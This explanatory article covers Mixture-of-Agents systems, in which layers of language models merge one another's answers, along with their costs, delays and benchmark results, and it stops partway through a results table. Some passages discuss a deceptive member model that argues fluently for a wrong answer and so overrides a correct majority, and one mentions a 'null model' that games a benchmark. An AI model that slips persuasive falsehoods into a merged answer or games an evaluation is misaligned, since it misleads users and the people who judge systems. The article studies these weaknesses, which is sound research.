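# Mixture-of-Agents: layered systems of language models and their robustness to bad members

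## What a Mixture-of-Agents system is

A Mixture-of-Agents system (MoA) is a group of language models that answer a question together. Several models each write an answer, further models read those answers and write new ones, and a last model merges these into the single reply that the user sees. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2024) proposed and named the design. Training a larger model is very expensive, and plenty of good models with different strengths already exist, so the team asked whether a group of them could do better than any one alone.

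A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Picking the token is called sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how random it is. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give nearly identical answers. Raising the temperature makes less likely tokens more probable, so the answers vary more. Wang and colleagues used 0.7 to get several different answers from one model.

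A language model responds using only its trained weights and its prompt. If the prompt includes another model's answer, the model can use that answer just as it uses the user's question. Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) depends on this, so anyone with access to a few models can build such a system through prompts, without retraining any of them.

Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) is also part of a wider shift in how developers use computation. For years, developers usually improved models by using more computation in training. More recently, they have also used more computation when a model answers, for example by letting it evaluate several answers and revise its response. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025), a study of deception in MoA systems, places MoA in this second line of work, except that the extra computation goes to several models instead of one.

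### One question through three layers

In an invented example, a user asks why Venus is hotter than Mercury, even though Mercury is closer to the Sun. The system has three layers, with three models in the first, three in the second and one in the third.

The three models in the first layer are the proposers. Each receives the question and nothing else, and none of them sees what the others write. The first proposer explains that the thick carbon dioxide atmosphere of Venus traps heat. The second gives the same explanation more vaguely, but adds that the surface of Venus is at roughly 465 °C and that Mercury, with almost no atmosphere, loses its heat at night. The third gets it wrong: its answer is that the clouds of Venus soak up more sunlight than Mercury's bare rock does. (They reflect most of it.)

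Each model in the second layer receives the question and all three of these answers. An answer included in a later model's prompt is called a reference. The second-layer models both read references and write answers for other models to read, so Wolf and colleagues call them aggregating proposers. Suppose two of these models drop the claim about the clouds and one keeps it.

The model in the last layer is the aggregator. It receives the question and the three second-layer answers, and writes the reply. Ideally, the reply covers the atmosphere and the two temperatures and leaves out the story about clouds soaking up sunlight. But the design doesn't guarantee this, and the aggregator could repeat the cloud story instead.

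Wolf and colleagues write the shape of such a system as the number of models in each layer, so this one is a 3-3-1. They also give the rule for passing text along. If x₁ is the user's question and yᵢ stands for all the answers from layer i, then the input to the next layer is

xᵢ₊₁ = ⊕(x₁, yᵢ)

where ⊕ means joining the texts end to end, usually with an added instruction on what to do with them. The question therefore reaches every layer, but an answer reaches only the layer directly after its own. In the example the aggregator never sees what the three proposers wrote. It sees only what the second layer made of it.

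A 3-3-1 system has seven members, counting every place in it, though Wolf and colleagues give the number of agents in this design as six in their abstract and seven in one of their figures. The same model can fill more than one place. In their main set-up, Wolf and colleagues used three models: WizardLM-2-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. Each filled one place in both of the first two layers, and Llama was also the aggregator. The default system of Wang and colleagues was a 6-6-1, with six models in each of the first two layers and one at the end. One model can even supply all the proposals if it is sampled repeatedly. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies the design to writing code for computer hardware, uses the names that have become common for these choices, Mixed-MoA for a system with different models as proposers and Self-MoA for one that samples a single model several times.

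Papers use these terms more loosely than the strict definitions, which reserve "proposer" for members of the first layer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), the conference version of the original paper, has no separate word for the middle layers and describes their members as aggregators that also serve as proposers. *ReM-MoA* (2026), a later variant, also calls the members of later layers "proposers".

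The 2024 paper also prints a real case with six proposers. The user wanted to talk about "Smooth", which they called "a song by Rob Thomas". Llama 3's draft described the song as a collaboration between Thomas and the guitarist Santana. WizardLM's draft included the song's twelve weeks at the top of the American chart. The aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, had also written one of the six drafts. Its merged reply stayed closer to its own wording about rock, pop and Latin music but included both of the other points. In the excerpts printed, no single draft contained all three points.

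### Five designs that look similar

An MoA is easy to confuse with other methods that combine models or answers. A mixture-of-experts model is a single model with many sub-networks and a small gating network that weights their outputs, so it combines numbers within one model, while an MoA combines finished texts from whole models. Routing picks one model for each question, usually before any model has answered, whereas every member of an MoA answers. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, which works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but cannot combine six different essays. Best-of-n selection draws n answers and returns the highest-scoring one unchanged, whereas an MoA's aggregator writes a new text. In multi-agent debate, the models reply to one another over several rounds, while text in an MoA only moves forward, so no member receives replies from the members that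 read its answer.

The first confusion, with mixture-of-experts, arises partly because Wang and colleagues took inspiration from that design and echoed its name. A Mixture-of-Agents system can also include mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral-8x22B, which is a member of both systems above.

Some systems blur the borders between MoA and related designs such as routing and debate. In the original MoA design, every member of one layer feeds every member of the next. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a router that picks members to suit the context. In *Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the members of a layer write corrections to each other's answers before anything goes to the next layer, which brings the system quite close to debate. Both are still MoA because models write new answers from other models'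 answers, layer after layer.

### Reading a score on AlpacaEval 2.0

Much of the evidence on MoA consists of scores on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark has 805 instructions, meant to resemble what people typed into the public demo of an early chatbot. The tested system and a fixed baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested system's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so 50% means the tested system is level with the baseline.

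The raw win rate had a serious flaw, which was that the judge liked long answers. Dubois and colleagues showed this with the rival model itself. Told to be as detailed as possible, it rose from 50% to 64.3% against its own ordinary answers; told to be concise, it fell to 22.9%. Their remedy is a regression that splits the judge's verdict into three parts:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

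The model part is the general difference in quality between the two systems. The length part is φ · tanh(Δ/σ), where Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict for this system. The tanh function makes the effect level off as the difference in length grows. The instruction part accounts for some tasks suiting one system better than the other. After fitting all three parts, Dubois and colleagues set the length part to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions. The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the system would win if both answers had the same length. Under this measure, the rival's range of win rates narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

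The correction matters more for MoA than for most systems because answers tend to grow longer as layers are added, as Wen and colleagues note. It also makes fairly small differences easier to interpret. On the March 2024 leaderboard, for example, Samba-CoE scored 27.6% by itself and 31.5% in a best-of-16 version, so choosing among sixteen answers added about four points.

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for such a score, in 2024, was a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports lower correlations with Chatbot Arena than benchmark makers had claimed at release, and lists AlpacaEval as one of the two worst cases. Model judges in general have also done badly in recent tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared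 21 of them and found that a judge's rank could shift by up to 14 places between benchmarks.

Even a benchmark that matched human votes perfectly could reward wrong answers, because a vote records a preference and people can prefer a wrong answer. AlpacaEval's maintainers warn in their documentation that automatic judges tend to weigh style above content such as factual accuracy, that the crowd workers who supplied the human comparisons had the same tendency, and that nobody should use the benchmark to decide whether to release a model. They also report that the GPT-4 judge in the benchmark's first version matched the majority verdict of human annotators 69.2% of the time and a single human 65.7%, but that always choosing the longer answer did almost as well, at 62.2%.

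Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured the problem directly by damaging one system's answers in different ways and scoring them on Arena-Hard-Auto, a similar benchmark. Changing one important fact in each answer to something false lowered the score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic and leaving the facts alone lowered it by 96%. These figures do not carry over exactly to AlpacaEval, because the benchmark was different and the judge was a small model, but tone probably affects AlpacaEval scores more than factual errors do as well. A bad member that gets a fluent falsehood into the final reply could therefore do real harm while lowering the system's score by only a few points. For this reason, a study of deception also needs tests with known right answers, and Wolf and colleagues used a multiple-choice reading test alongside AlpacaEval.

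The scores are also out of date. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, dates the official leaderboard's last update to December 27, 2024, and notes that the top entry, at 86.46%, is a "null model" built to show that the benchmark can be gamed. Newer single models have overtaken the early MoA systems. Wen and colleagues measured 73.49% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone, compared with 65.1% for the first MoA, and 88.56% for a plain MoA of five models from 2025. A score from 2024 still shows whether a group beat its own members under the same judge, but not how that group would compare with a current model.

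### The assumption of good faith

The third proposer's mistake in the Venus example was unintentional, and the original design allows for such mistakes. In an instruction placed before the references, Wang and colleagues tell the aggregator that some of the information may be "biased or incorrect" and that it should read critically. But the instruction makes no provision for a member that deliberately promotes a wrong answer. Such a member can choose its arguments and invent evidence, and the aggregator, which sees only the texts, may be unable to tell its answer from a good one. This is a practical risk if different parties run the members, which the design permits. Wolf and colleagues found that every existing implementation was built on the assumption that all members act in good faith, and in their own tests a single deceptive member cancelled the gains.

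## How the layers produce an answer

When all its members answer honestly, an MoA gets its gains from a short procedure. Together AI's documentation page *Together mixture of agents (MoA)* implements a two-layer version in about fifty lines of code. Together AI sells access to open models, and the original paper's five authors all had ties to the company.

### From one layer to the next

Wang and colleagues number the layers from 1 to l and write Aᵢⱼ for model j in layer i. The first layer's input, x₁, is the user's question. If layer i has n models, its output is

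yᵢ = ⊕[Aᵢ₁(xᵢ), …, Aᵢₙ(xᵢ)] + x₁

and this output becomes the input of the next layer, so xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ.

In the formula, Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ) is the text that one model writes in response to the layer's input. ⊕ means putting all n texts into a fixed template, the aggregation prompt, and the plus sign means attaching the user's question. In Wolf and colleagues' rule for passing text along, ⊕ only means joining the texts. *Balancing Act* (Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for joining the texts and adding the instruction, which is clearer, but the procedure is the same.

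The last layer is an exception, because applying the formula there would produce another prompt instead of a reply. That layer has a single model, and its output, Aₗ₁(xₗ), goes straight to the user.

In code, the process is a loop over the layers. Together AI's three-layer example uses four open models in each of the first two layers and an aggregator in the third (4-4-1). In its two-layer example, the aggregator receives the instruction and the four answers but not the user's question, so it has to infer the question from the answers. Argilla's *MixtureOfAgentsLLM*, a ready-made software library component, defines the design with three settings: a list of proposers, an aggregator and a number of rounds. Three proposers and two rounds give a 3-3-1.

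### The aggregation prompt

The template's instruction is about ninety words long, and the models in the middle layers receive the same one as the aggregator. Wang and colleagues explain that several open-source models have answered the user's latest query, and ask for one high-quality response that combines these answers. They warn the model about biased or incorrect information and tell it not to just copy what it reads. The response should be accurate, comprehensive, coherent and well organized. The answers are listed by number after the instruction.

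The list does not include the models' names, so the model reading the prompt can distinguish a strong member's answer from a weak one's only by the text. The instruction also gives no rule for disagreements. If four references give one date and two give another, that model has to choose whether to follow the majority. The request for a comprehensive reply may be one reason MoA answers tend to be long.

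The instruction and the references go into the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put directions to the model. The user's question comes after it.

An MoA works entirely through prompts, so a developer can use a model without access to its weights, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and can replace an old member by changing a name in a list. This also saves the cost of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage, but a developer pays for training once and for an MoA's extra calls with every question. A basic MoA also doesn't learn from use, so if one member is wrong every day for a month, its answers are still included in the next prompt on the same terms as the others.

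### Choosing the members

Wang and colleagues say the models in a layer should be chosen for performance and diversity. In the June 2024 version of their paper, the average win rate of the models in one layer helps to decide whether they are suitable for the next; the conference version says only that each model's win rate matters. They include diversity because they found that answers from different models helped more than repeated answers from one model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) re-examined that finding.

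In practice, the default system uses the same six models in both of its full layers, rather than a separate selection for each. The models are Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen1.5-72B, WizardLM-8x22B, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and DBRX.

In an appendix to the conference version, Wang and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of proposers. They fixed a two-layer system with Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator and used an optimization program to compare mixtures of proposers on 50 questions from AlpacaEval and 50 from Arena-Hard. The program dropped Mixtral and DBRX and filled three of the six places with Llama-3-70B. This mixture scored 62.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which they compare with 59.3% for the standard two-layer system. But the standard system has a weaker aggregator. With Qwen1.5-110B in that role, the original six proposers had already reached 61.3%, so the search probably added less than a percentage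 point. The search questions also came from two of the benchmarks used for the final scores, which makes even that small gain doubtful.

### Collaborativeness

The design is based on an observation that Wang and colleagues call collaborativeness. A language model tends to write a better answer when it can see other models' answers, even if those models are weaker. To test this, they scored six models on AlpacaEval 2.0, first alone and then as the aggregator of answers from all six. Every model scored higher as an aggregator. Qwen1.5-110B, for example, rose from 43.9% to 61.3%.

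That rise of 17 points doesn't prove that answers from weaker models help, though. One of the six references was Qwen's own draft, and revising that draft with no other references raised its score to 47.8%. Another reference came from WizardLM, which scored 51.3% on its own and was already better than Qwen. WizardLM is a fairer test because the other five models were all weaker, and it gained only 1.6 points.

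Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment in the conference version, which used four models of at most nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Gemma 2 9B scored 48.5% alone, and the other three scored between 16.6% and 26.1%. When Gemma aggregated answers from all four models, it scored 56.5%. Some of that eight-point gain may come from revision, because the references again included Gemma's own draft and no run gave Gemma only that draft. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, Gemma's score fell from 8.49 alone to 8.44 as the aggregator.

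A weak answer can still contain something useful. In one case printed by Wang and colleagues, all six proposers answered the question "How do you become an author?" poorly. The judge gave the best draft, from Llama, a 16% chance of beating the baseline's answer and gave four of the others 0%. The merged answer, which took advice from several drafts, such as choosing a niche, finishing the work and marketing it, had a 33% chance. It was also a longer list than any of the drafts in the printed excerpts, and the percentages are not corrected for length.

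Later work in other settings supports the general idea, but it also suggests that a weak contribution can make a strong model perform worse. *CoLM* (2025) tested a related design on models that process images as well as text. Weaker models gained the most from shared answers, though GPT-4o also gained on some benchmarks. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) had pairs of models solve mazes together. OpenAI's o3, a strong model, could veto its partner's bad moves, yet pairs of o3 and a weaker model did not match o3's own level. With GPT-4.1 mini as the partner, the pair scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when the weaker model did, and in one exchange o3 partly copied its partner's way of writing. The maze is a harsher test than an MoA because neither partner could finish it alone, while an aggregator can ignore a bad reference and write its own answer.

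### Thirteen calls for one reply

The default 6-6-1 system calls a model thirteen times for each question. How much text this involves is easy to calculate for a question of 100 tokens and answers of 500 tokens each, leaving out the instruction:

| Layer | Calls | Tokens each model reads | Tokens the layer reads | Tokens the layer writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 100 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Second | 6 | 100 + 6 × 500 = 3,100 | 18,600 | 3,000 |
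| Aggregator | 1 | 3,100 | 3,100 | 500 |
| Total | 13 | | 22,300 | 6,500 |

One model alone would read 100 tokens and write 500. The MoA therefore writes 13 times as much and reads 223 times as much. (The instruction adds fewer than a thousand tokens over the seven calls that use it.)

Most of the reading happens in the second layer, where six models each read all six answers. For a question of q tokens, answers of a tokens and a width of n models, a full layer after the first reads

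n × (q + n × a) = nq + n²a

The n² appears because a wider layer has more models and each model also has more to read. The second layer reads 4,800 tokens with three models per layer, 18,600 with six, and 73,200 with twelve. Adding layers increases the total only linearly, since each extra full layer of six models adds another 18,600 tokens of reading and 3,000 of writing.

The assumption of 500 tokens suits ordinary chat models but not reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, measured six models of each type on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The ordinary models wrote an average of 518 tokens per question and the reasoning models 3,289. Thirteen calls at the higher figure would produce about 43,000 tokens. If the system also passed the full reasoning from layer to layer, its members would read about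 139,000 tokens per question. A developer can avoid most of that reading by passing on only the finished answers. The members would still write the reasoning, however, and Mitra and colleagues identify output length as the main cost of running an MoA.

### Why the user waits

The models in one layer can work at the same time, but the next layer can't start until it has all their answers. The time for a reply is therefore the sum of the times taken by the slowest model in each layer. Adding a layer always makes the reply slower, but adding models to a layer need not, provided that none of them is slower than the models already there.

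If every model writes 50 tokens a second, and we ignore reading time, a single model finishes a 500-token answer in ten seconds and shows its first words almost at once. In a 6-6-1, the user sees nothing for twenty seconds, because both full layers have to finish before the aggregator can start, and the reply is complete after thirty. Chat services usually hide part of the delay by displaying words as the model writes them, but an MoA can do this only with the aggregator's text. Wang and colleagues list the delay before the first word as the method's main limitation.

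Measurements fit this account quite well. *MoA is All You Need* (2024), which describes a system at the fund manager Vanguard, reports that the four calls in a 3-1 design took 4.07 times as long as a single model when run one after another. Running the three proposers in parallel reduced this to 2.24 times, close to the factor of two expected from two layers. *FinSAgent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings and compares it with an MoA that had two rounds of answers and a final merge. The FinSAgent system does most of its work in one parallel pass and took about 53% as long as the MoA.

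One slow member can delay the final answer, and mixing reasoning models with ordinary ones makes this worse. Mitra and colleagues ran a large batch of questions on four graphics processors, with three models answering each question. For most questions, two of the three agreed, and the second matching answer arrived a median of 260 seconds after the batch started. The last of the three answers arrived after a median of 465 seconds.

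Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer layers, since the first merge brings the largest gain. They also suggest merging answers in chunks so the aggregator can start earlier, but they left this for future work. In its documentation, Together AI recommends MoA for jobs where delay matters less, such as generating training data.

### The results of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested three versions. The main one was a 6-6-1 that used only open models. MoA-Lite was a 6-1 with the smaller Qwen1.5-72B as its aggregator, and the third version kept the three layers but used GPT-4o as the aggregator. The table compares them with two OpenAI models of the time and with two of their member models. Arena-Hard, which the team added in the conference version, has 500 difficult user queries.

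| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoA with GPT-4o as aggregator | 65.7% | 78.7% | 90.3% | 9.40 |
| MoA, open models only | 65.1% | 59.8% | 77.4% | 9.25 |
| MoA-Lite | 59.3% | 57.0% | 71.3% | 9.18 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 57.5% | 51.3% | 79.2% | 9.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 46.1% | 82.0% | 9.31 |
| WizardLM-8x22B alone | 51.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% | 8.78 |
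| Qwen1.5-110B alone | 43.9% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 8.96 |

MoA scored 65.1% on a well-known benchmark, against GPT-4o's 57.5%. A group of freely available models had beaten the leading commercial model of the time, and even the cheaper two-layer version, MoA-Lite, was slightly ahead. Abdulaal and colleagues, mostly at the drug company AstraZeneca and University College London, rebuilt MoA-Lite from the same models and got a similar result, 59.5%.

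The results on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are less favorable. On Arena-Hard, the open-model system scored below GPT-4o, and MoA-Lite only equalled WizardLM, one of its members. The paper's abstract lists Arena-Hard among the benchmarks on which MoA surpassed GPT-4o, but this is true only of the version that uses GPT-4o as its aggregator. On MT-Bench, the open-model system led GPT-4o by 0.06 points on a ten-point scale, less than the variation between its runs. Wang and colleagues point out that single models already scored above 9 on MT-Bench, which leaves little room for improvement.

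WizardLM alone had a higher raw win rate than the open-model MoA, 62.3% to 59.8%, but after the correction for length, the MoA led by almost 14 points.

FLASK, a benchmark that scores twelve skills, gives some idea of what the merging improved. The open-model MoA did better than GPT-4o on correctness, factuality, completeness, insightfulness and metacognition, but worse on conciseness. Wang and colleagues described its answers as "marginally more verbose" in June 2024 and as "moderately" more verbose in the conference version. They also reduced the list of skills on which it clearly beat Qwen1.5-110B, its aggregator, from seven in the June version to three in the conference version: robustness, correctness and insightfulness.

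All these scores depend on a model acting as judge. The June 2024 version also includes one test with known right answers, a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, and the conference version adds three more, covering general knowledge, common sense and multi-step reasoning. In that version, a two-layer MoA beat its best single member on all four tests by one to three percentage points. On MATH, it solved 57.0% of the problems, compared with 54.4% for WizardLM alone. Abdulaal and colleagues' copy also beat its best member, by nearly five points on MATH but by less than a point on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which Llama-3-70B already scored 93%. These gains are much smaller than the jump on AlpacaEval, so that jump probably reflects fuller and better-presented answers more than greater accuracy.

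### The price of the gains

In their budget analysis, Wang and colleagues plotted each system's length-controlled win rate against its average cost per question. They used list prices from May 22, 2024, with Together AI's own prices for the open models. By their calculation, the MoA systems were on the Pareto front, meaning that no cheaper system scored as well, while GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were not. MoA-Lite cost about the same as GPT-4o and scored 1.8 points more. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by about 4 points at less than half the price.

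In the conference version, an MoA with one merge cost $0.00852 per question and scored 61.3%. With two merges, it cost $0.03150 and scored 65.7% (slightly above the 65.1% in the main results). The first merge added 17 points to the score of Qwen1.5-110B alone, while the second added about 4 more and made each question 3.7 times as expensive. That increase is close to the fourfold increase in tokens in the worked example, where a 6-1 system reads and writes 7,200 tokens in total and a 6-6-1 system 28,800.

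Two earlier multi-agent methods did worse at nearly the same cost. MAD, a form of debate, scored 53.5% after one round and 50.6% after two, and ReConcile, a discussion that ends in a weighted vote, stayed below 48%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since both were designed for questions with short, definite answers. Wang and colleagues rewrote both methods' prompts for open-ended chat and removed ReConcile's confidence levels.

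The team made a similar plot for computation, as a stand-in for delay. This plot is less reliable because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so the team used a rumored figure.

A year later, Together AI named high computing costs and complexity as the two main obstacles to using MoA in practice, and proposed training a smaller model to imitate the group. Whether an MoA saves money depends mostly on how much cheaper its members are than the model it replaces. At the September 2026 prices listed in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the same thirteen calls would cost about $0.007 if every member were priced like GLM 5.3 Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One 500-token answer from Anthropic's much larger Opus 5 would cost about $0.013, nearly twice as much, and thirteen calls to Opus 5 would cost about $0.27.

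## Merging answers compared with choosing or voting

A developer with six drafts could choose the most common answer or send out the best draft unchanged. Both are simpler than merging the drafts, so merging is worthwhile only if it produces better results than both.

### Three ways to combine answers

Suppose n members answer a question q. They write the texts y₁, …, yₙ, which end in the final answers a₁, …, aₙ.

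**Voting** returns the most common final answer, meaning the a with the largest count

votes(a) = Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if member i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise. Voting needs no further model call, but it does need a way to tell whether two answers are equal. That rules out essays, and code is difficult too because, as *DIANOIA* (2026) points out, correct programs for one task can take many forms, so the right answers split the vote among themselves.

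Voting also amplifies whatever the members tend to do. Take a yes-or-no question and three members that err independently. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and a single member would do better. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, work out the general case for repeated samples from one model. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer. If that answer is right, the chance of an error shrinks exponentially, and if it is wrong, an error becomes nearly certain. In their tests of 13 open models on GSM8K, one sample was right 34.3% of the time and at least one of thirty was right 54.4% of the time, but voting captured almost none of the difference. (The scores are low because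 the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning.)

**Selection** returns the text yⱼ with the highest score s(q, yⱼ), unchanged. The score can come from a reward model, which developers train to grade answers, or from a language model that reads the candidates and picks the best. Selection works for essays as well as numbers, but it can't return a right answer that no member wrote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured this limit with three open reasoning models and 150 competition mathematics questions. A vote over 16 responses was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7%, so even a perfect selector could have corrected only 43% of the wrong votes.

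Real selectors do much worse than that. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter reward model choose among eight solutions to each problem from AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. Its choices were right 56.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% for voting.

**Synthesis** gives a model the question and all the candidate answers, and the model writes a new answer. Every merge in an MoA works this way. The new answer may differ from all the candidates, so synthesis can succeed when every candidate is wrong, but it can also spoil an answer that all the members agreed on. The model must be able to read several long texts critically, and its context window must fit them all. The model may also copy one draft or adopt the majority answer, so the reply alone doesn't show how it was produced.

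### What the aggregator does with the drafts

Wang and colleagues ran two analyses to test whether the aggregator merges the drafts or just picks one. In the first, they used their usual aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, as a ranker that chose the best of the six drafts, and they scored that draft on AlpacaEval. The full MoA scored well above the ranker. They concluded that the aggregator does more than select a draft and "potentially performs sophisticated aggregation" over all of them.

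The second analysis compared the wording of the merged reply with each draft. It ranked the six drafts for each question by their overlap with the reply, using BLEU, a measure of shared runs of words, and separately by the GPT-4 judge's preference. The two rankings correlated positively, so the reply tended to share more wording with the drafts that the judge preferred. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

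Their conclusion that the aggregator does more than copy a draft is fairly well supported. In the case about becoming an author, the merged reply had twice the best draft's chance of winning, which selecting a single draft could not have achieved. Their description of the aggregation as "sophisticated" is harder to justify. The ranker's prompt told it to output only a model's identifier, so it had to decide without written reasoning, while the aggregator could write hundreds of tokens. A reply that combines six lists of advice is also fuller than any one of them, and the judge may prefer it for that reason even after the correction for length.

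The correlation between phrase overlap and draft quality could appear even if the aggregator had never read the drafts, because a good reply written from scratch would probably share more phrases with good drafts than with bad ones.

The aggregator may also do better because it gets a second attempt at the question. On AlpacaEval this can't explain much, since Qwen gained only about 4 of its 17 points by revising its own draft alone. It may matter more for questions with a definite answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let models revise their GSM8K answers after reading their peers' answers, accuracy rose by 26.5 points with one peer and by 26.6 with 29 peers. Part of that gain probably came from reasoning before answering, which most of the models had no chance to do in the first round.

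Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested the second-attempt explanation directly. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, received a competition problem with four draft solutions and wrote a merged answer. In the control, the same model solved the problem again without seeing any drafts. The results depend heavily on how many of the drafts were right:

| Right drafts among the four | Merged answer | Fresh attempt | Voting |
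|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four drafts were wrong, the model still produced a right answer 15.5% of the time, but it did considerably better without the drafts, so this is not good evidence of clever recombination. The drafts seem to have cut the model's own work short. With them, it wrote an average of 1,737 tokens instead of 8,310, and on the AIME problems 84.5% of its wrong answers matched one of the drafts, compared with 37.1% when it hadn't seen them. The wrong answers in the drafts don't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because drafts for unrelated problems also lowered it.

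When two or more drafts were correct, the model did about as well with a list of only the final answers as with the full solutions, at least when Farmanfarmaian scored the last answer in each response. This suggests that the model was choosing an answer rather than merging the drafts. It could still combine drafts when the task required it. In an artificial task where the answer was the sum of two numbers from two different wrong drafts, the model was right 76.7% of the time with the drafts and never without them.

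These results come from one small, untrained aggregator and 60 problems. The loss with four wrong drafts was barely statistically significant, and neither the gain with one right draft nor voting's lead with two or more right drafts was significant. Still, the results are a reason to read the 2024 claim narrowly. The aggregator probably does combine points from several drafts in open-ended chat, as in the reply about "Smooth", but it may mostly choose among drafts when a problem has one right answer.

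### Good proposers and good aggregators

Wang and colleagues also tested each of their six models as an aggregator and as a proposer. To score a model as an aggregator, they had it merge drafts from all six models. To score it as a proposer, they had Qwen1.5-110B merge its drafts. All scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the score for DBRX alone comes from Li and colleagues.

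| Model | Alone | As aggregator | As proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.4% | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 30.9% | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| DBRX | 25.4% | 41.5% | 55.1% |

WizardLM was the best proposer but only the third-best aggregator. Llama was the second-best proposer and the second-worst aggregator, although Wang and colleagues describe it as effective in both roles.

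A proposer's draft only has to contain something useful, because another model decides what to keep and how to word it. The aggregator has to read six long answers, notice where they conflict, leave out the errors and write the text that the judge sees, so its style directly affects the score. The gap between WizardLM's 63.8% as a proposer and 52.9% as an aggregator therefore isn't purely a difference in skill, because Qwen wrote the final reply in the proposer test.

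The ranking of aggregators changes with the task. On the MATH problems, with the same six proposers and one merge, Llama was the best aggregator at 58.4%, compared with 57.4% for WizardLM and 52.6% for Qwen1.5-72B. Llama alone solved 45.6%, fewer than WizardLM or Qwen1.5-110B, so a model's own accuracy doesn't fully explain how well it merges answers.

It helps if the merging model is good at the task. Li and colleagues had a general 7B model merge solutions from a specialist mathematics model, and it scored 68.4% on MATH, slightly below the 69.6% that the specialist scored alone. When the specialist merged the solutions instead, the score was 69.8%.

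### Two wrong answers against one right answer

Suppose a coat costs $80. The shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? Two proposers write that the changes cancel out and answer $80. The third calculates 80 × 1.25 = 100, then 100 × 0.75 = 75, and answers $75.

Voting returns $80 regardless of the reasoning in the third text, because it counts only the final answers. A selector reads all three texts and returns one unchanged. It returns the third if it checks the arithmetic, but one that answers $80 if it treats agreement as evidence. An aggregator can make the same mistake, but it can also do the calculation itself, and it might add that the cut is larger than the rise because it applies to a higher price.

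Now suppose that two proposers correctly answer $75 and the third argues fluently for $80. Voting still returns $75, but the selector and the aggregator may return $80 because of the third proposer's argument. A lone right answer can win only if an argument can override the majority, and this also means that a deceptive member can win by arguing persuasively for a wrong answer.

Ma and Zhang call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. With R rescues and D regressions over N questions, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N compared with voting. A high rescue rate therefore helps little if the method also overturns many right majorities, which are usually far more common than wrong ones.

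*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both sides for several ways of combining answers from small open models. The judge picks an answer, and the solver solves the problem again. AgentAuditor, the paper's own method, finds where the members' reasoning splits and has a model compare only the next few steps on each branch. The table gives the share of correct results on GSM8K and on AMC, a smaller set of competition problems.

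| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
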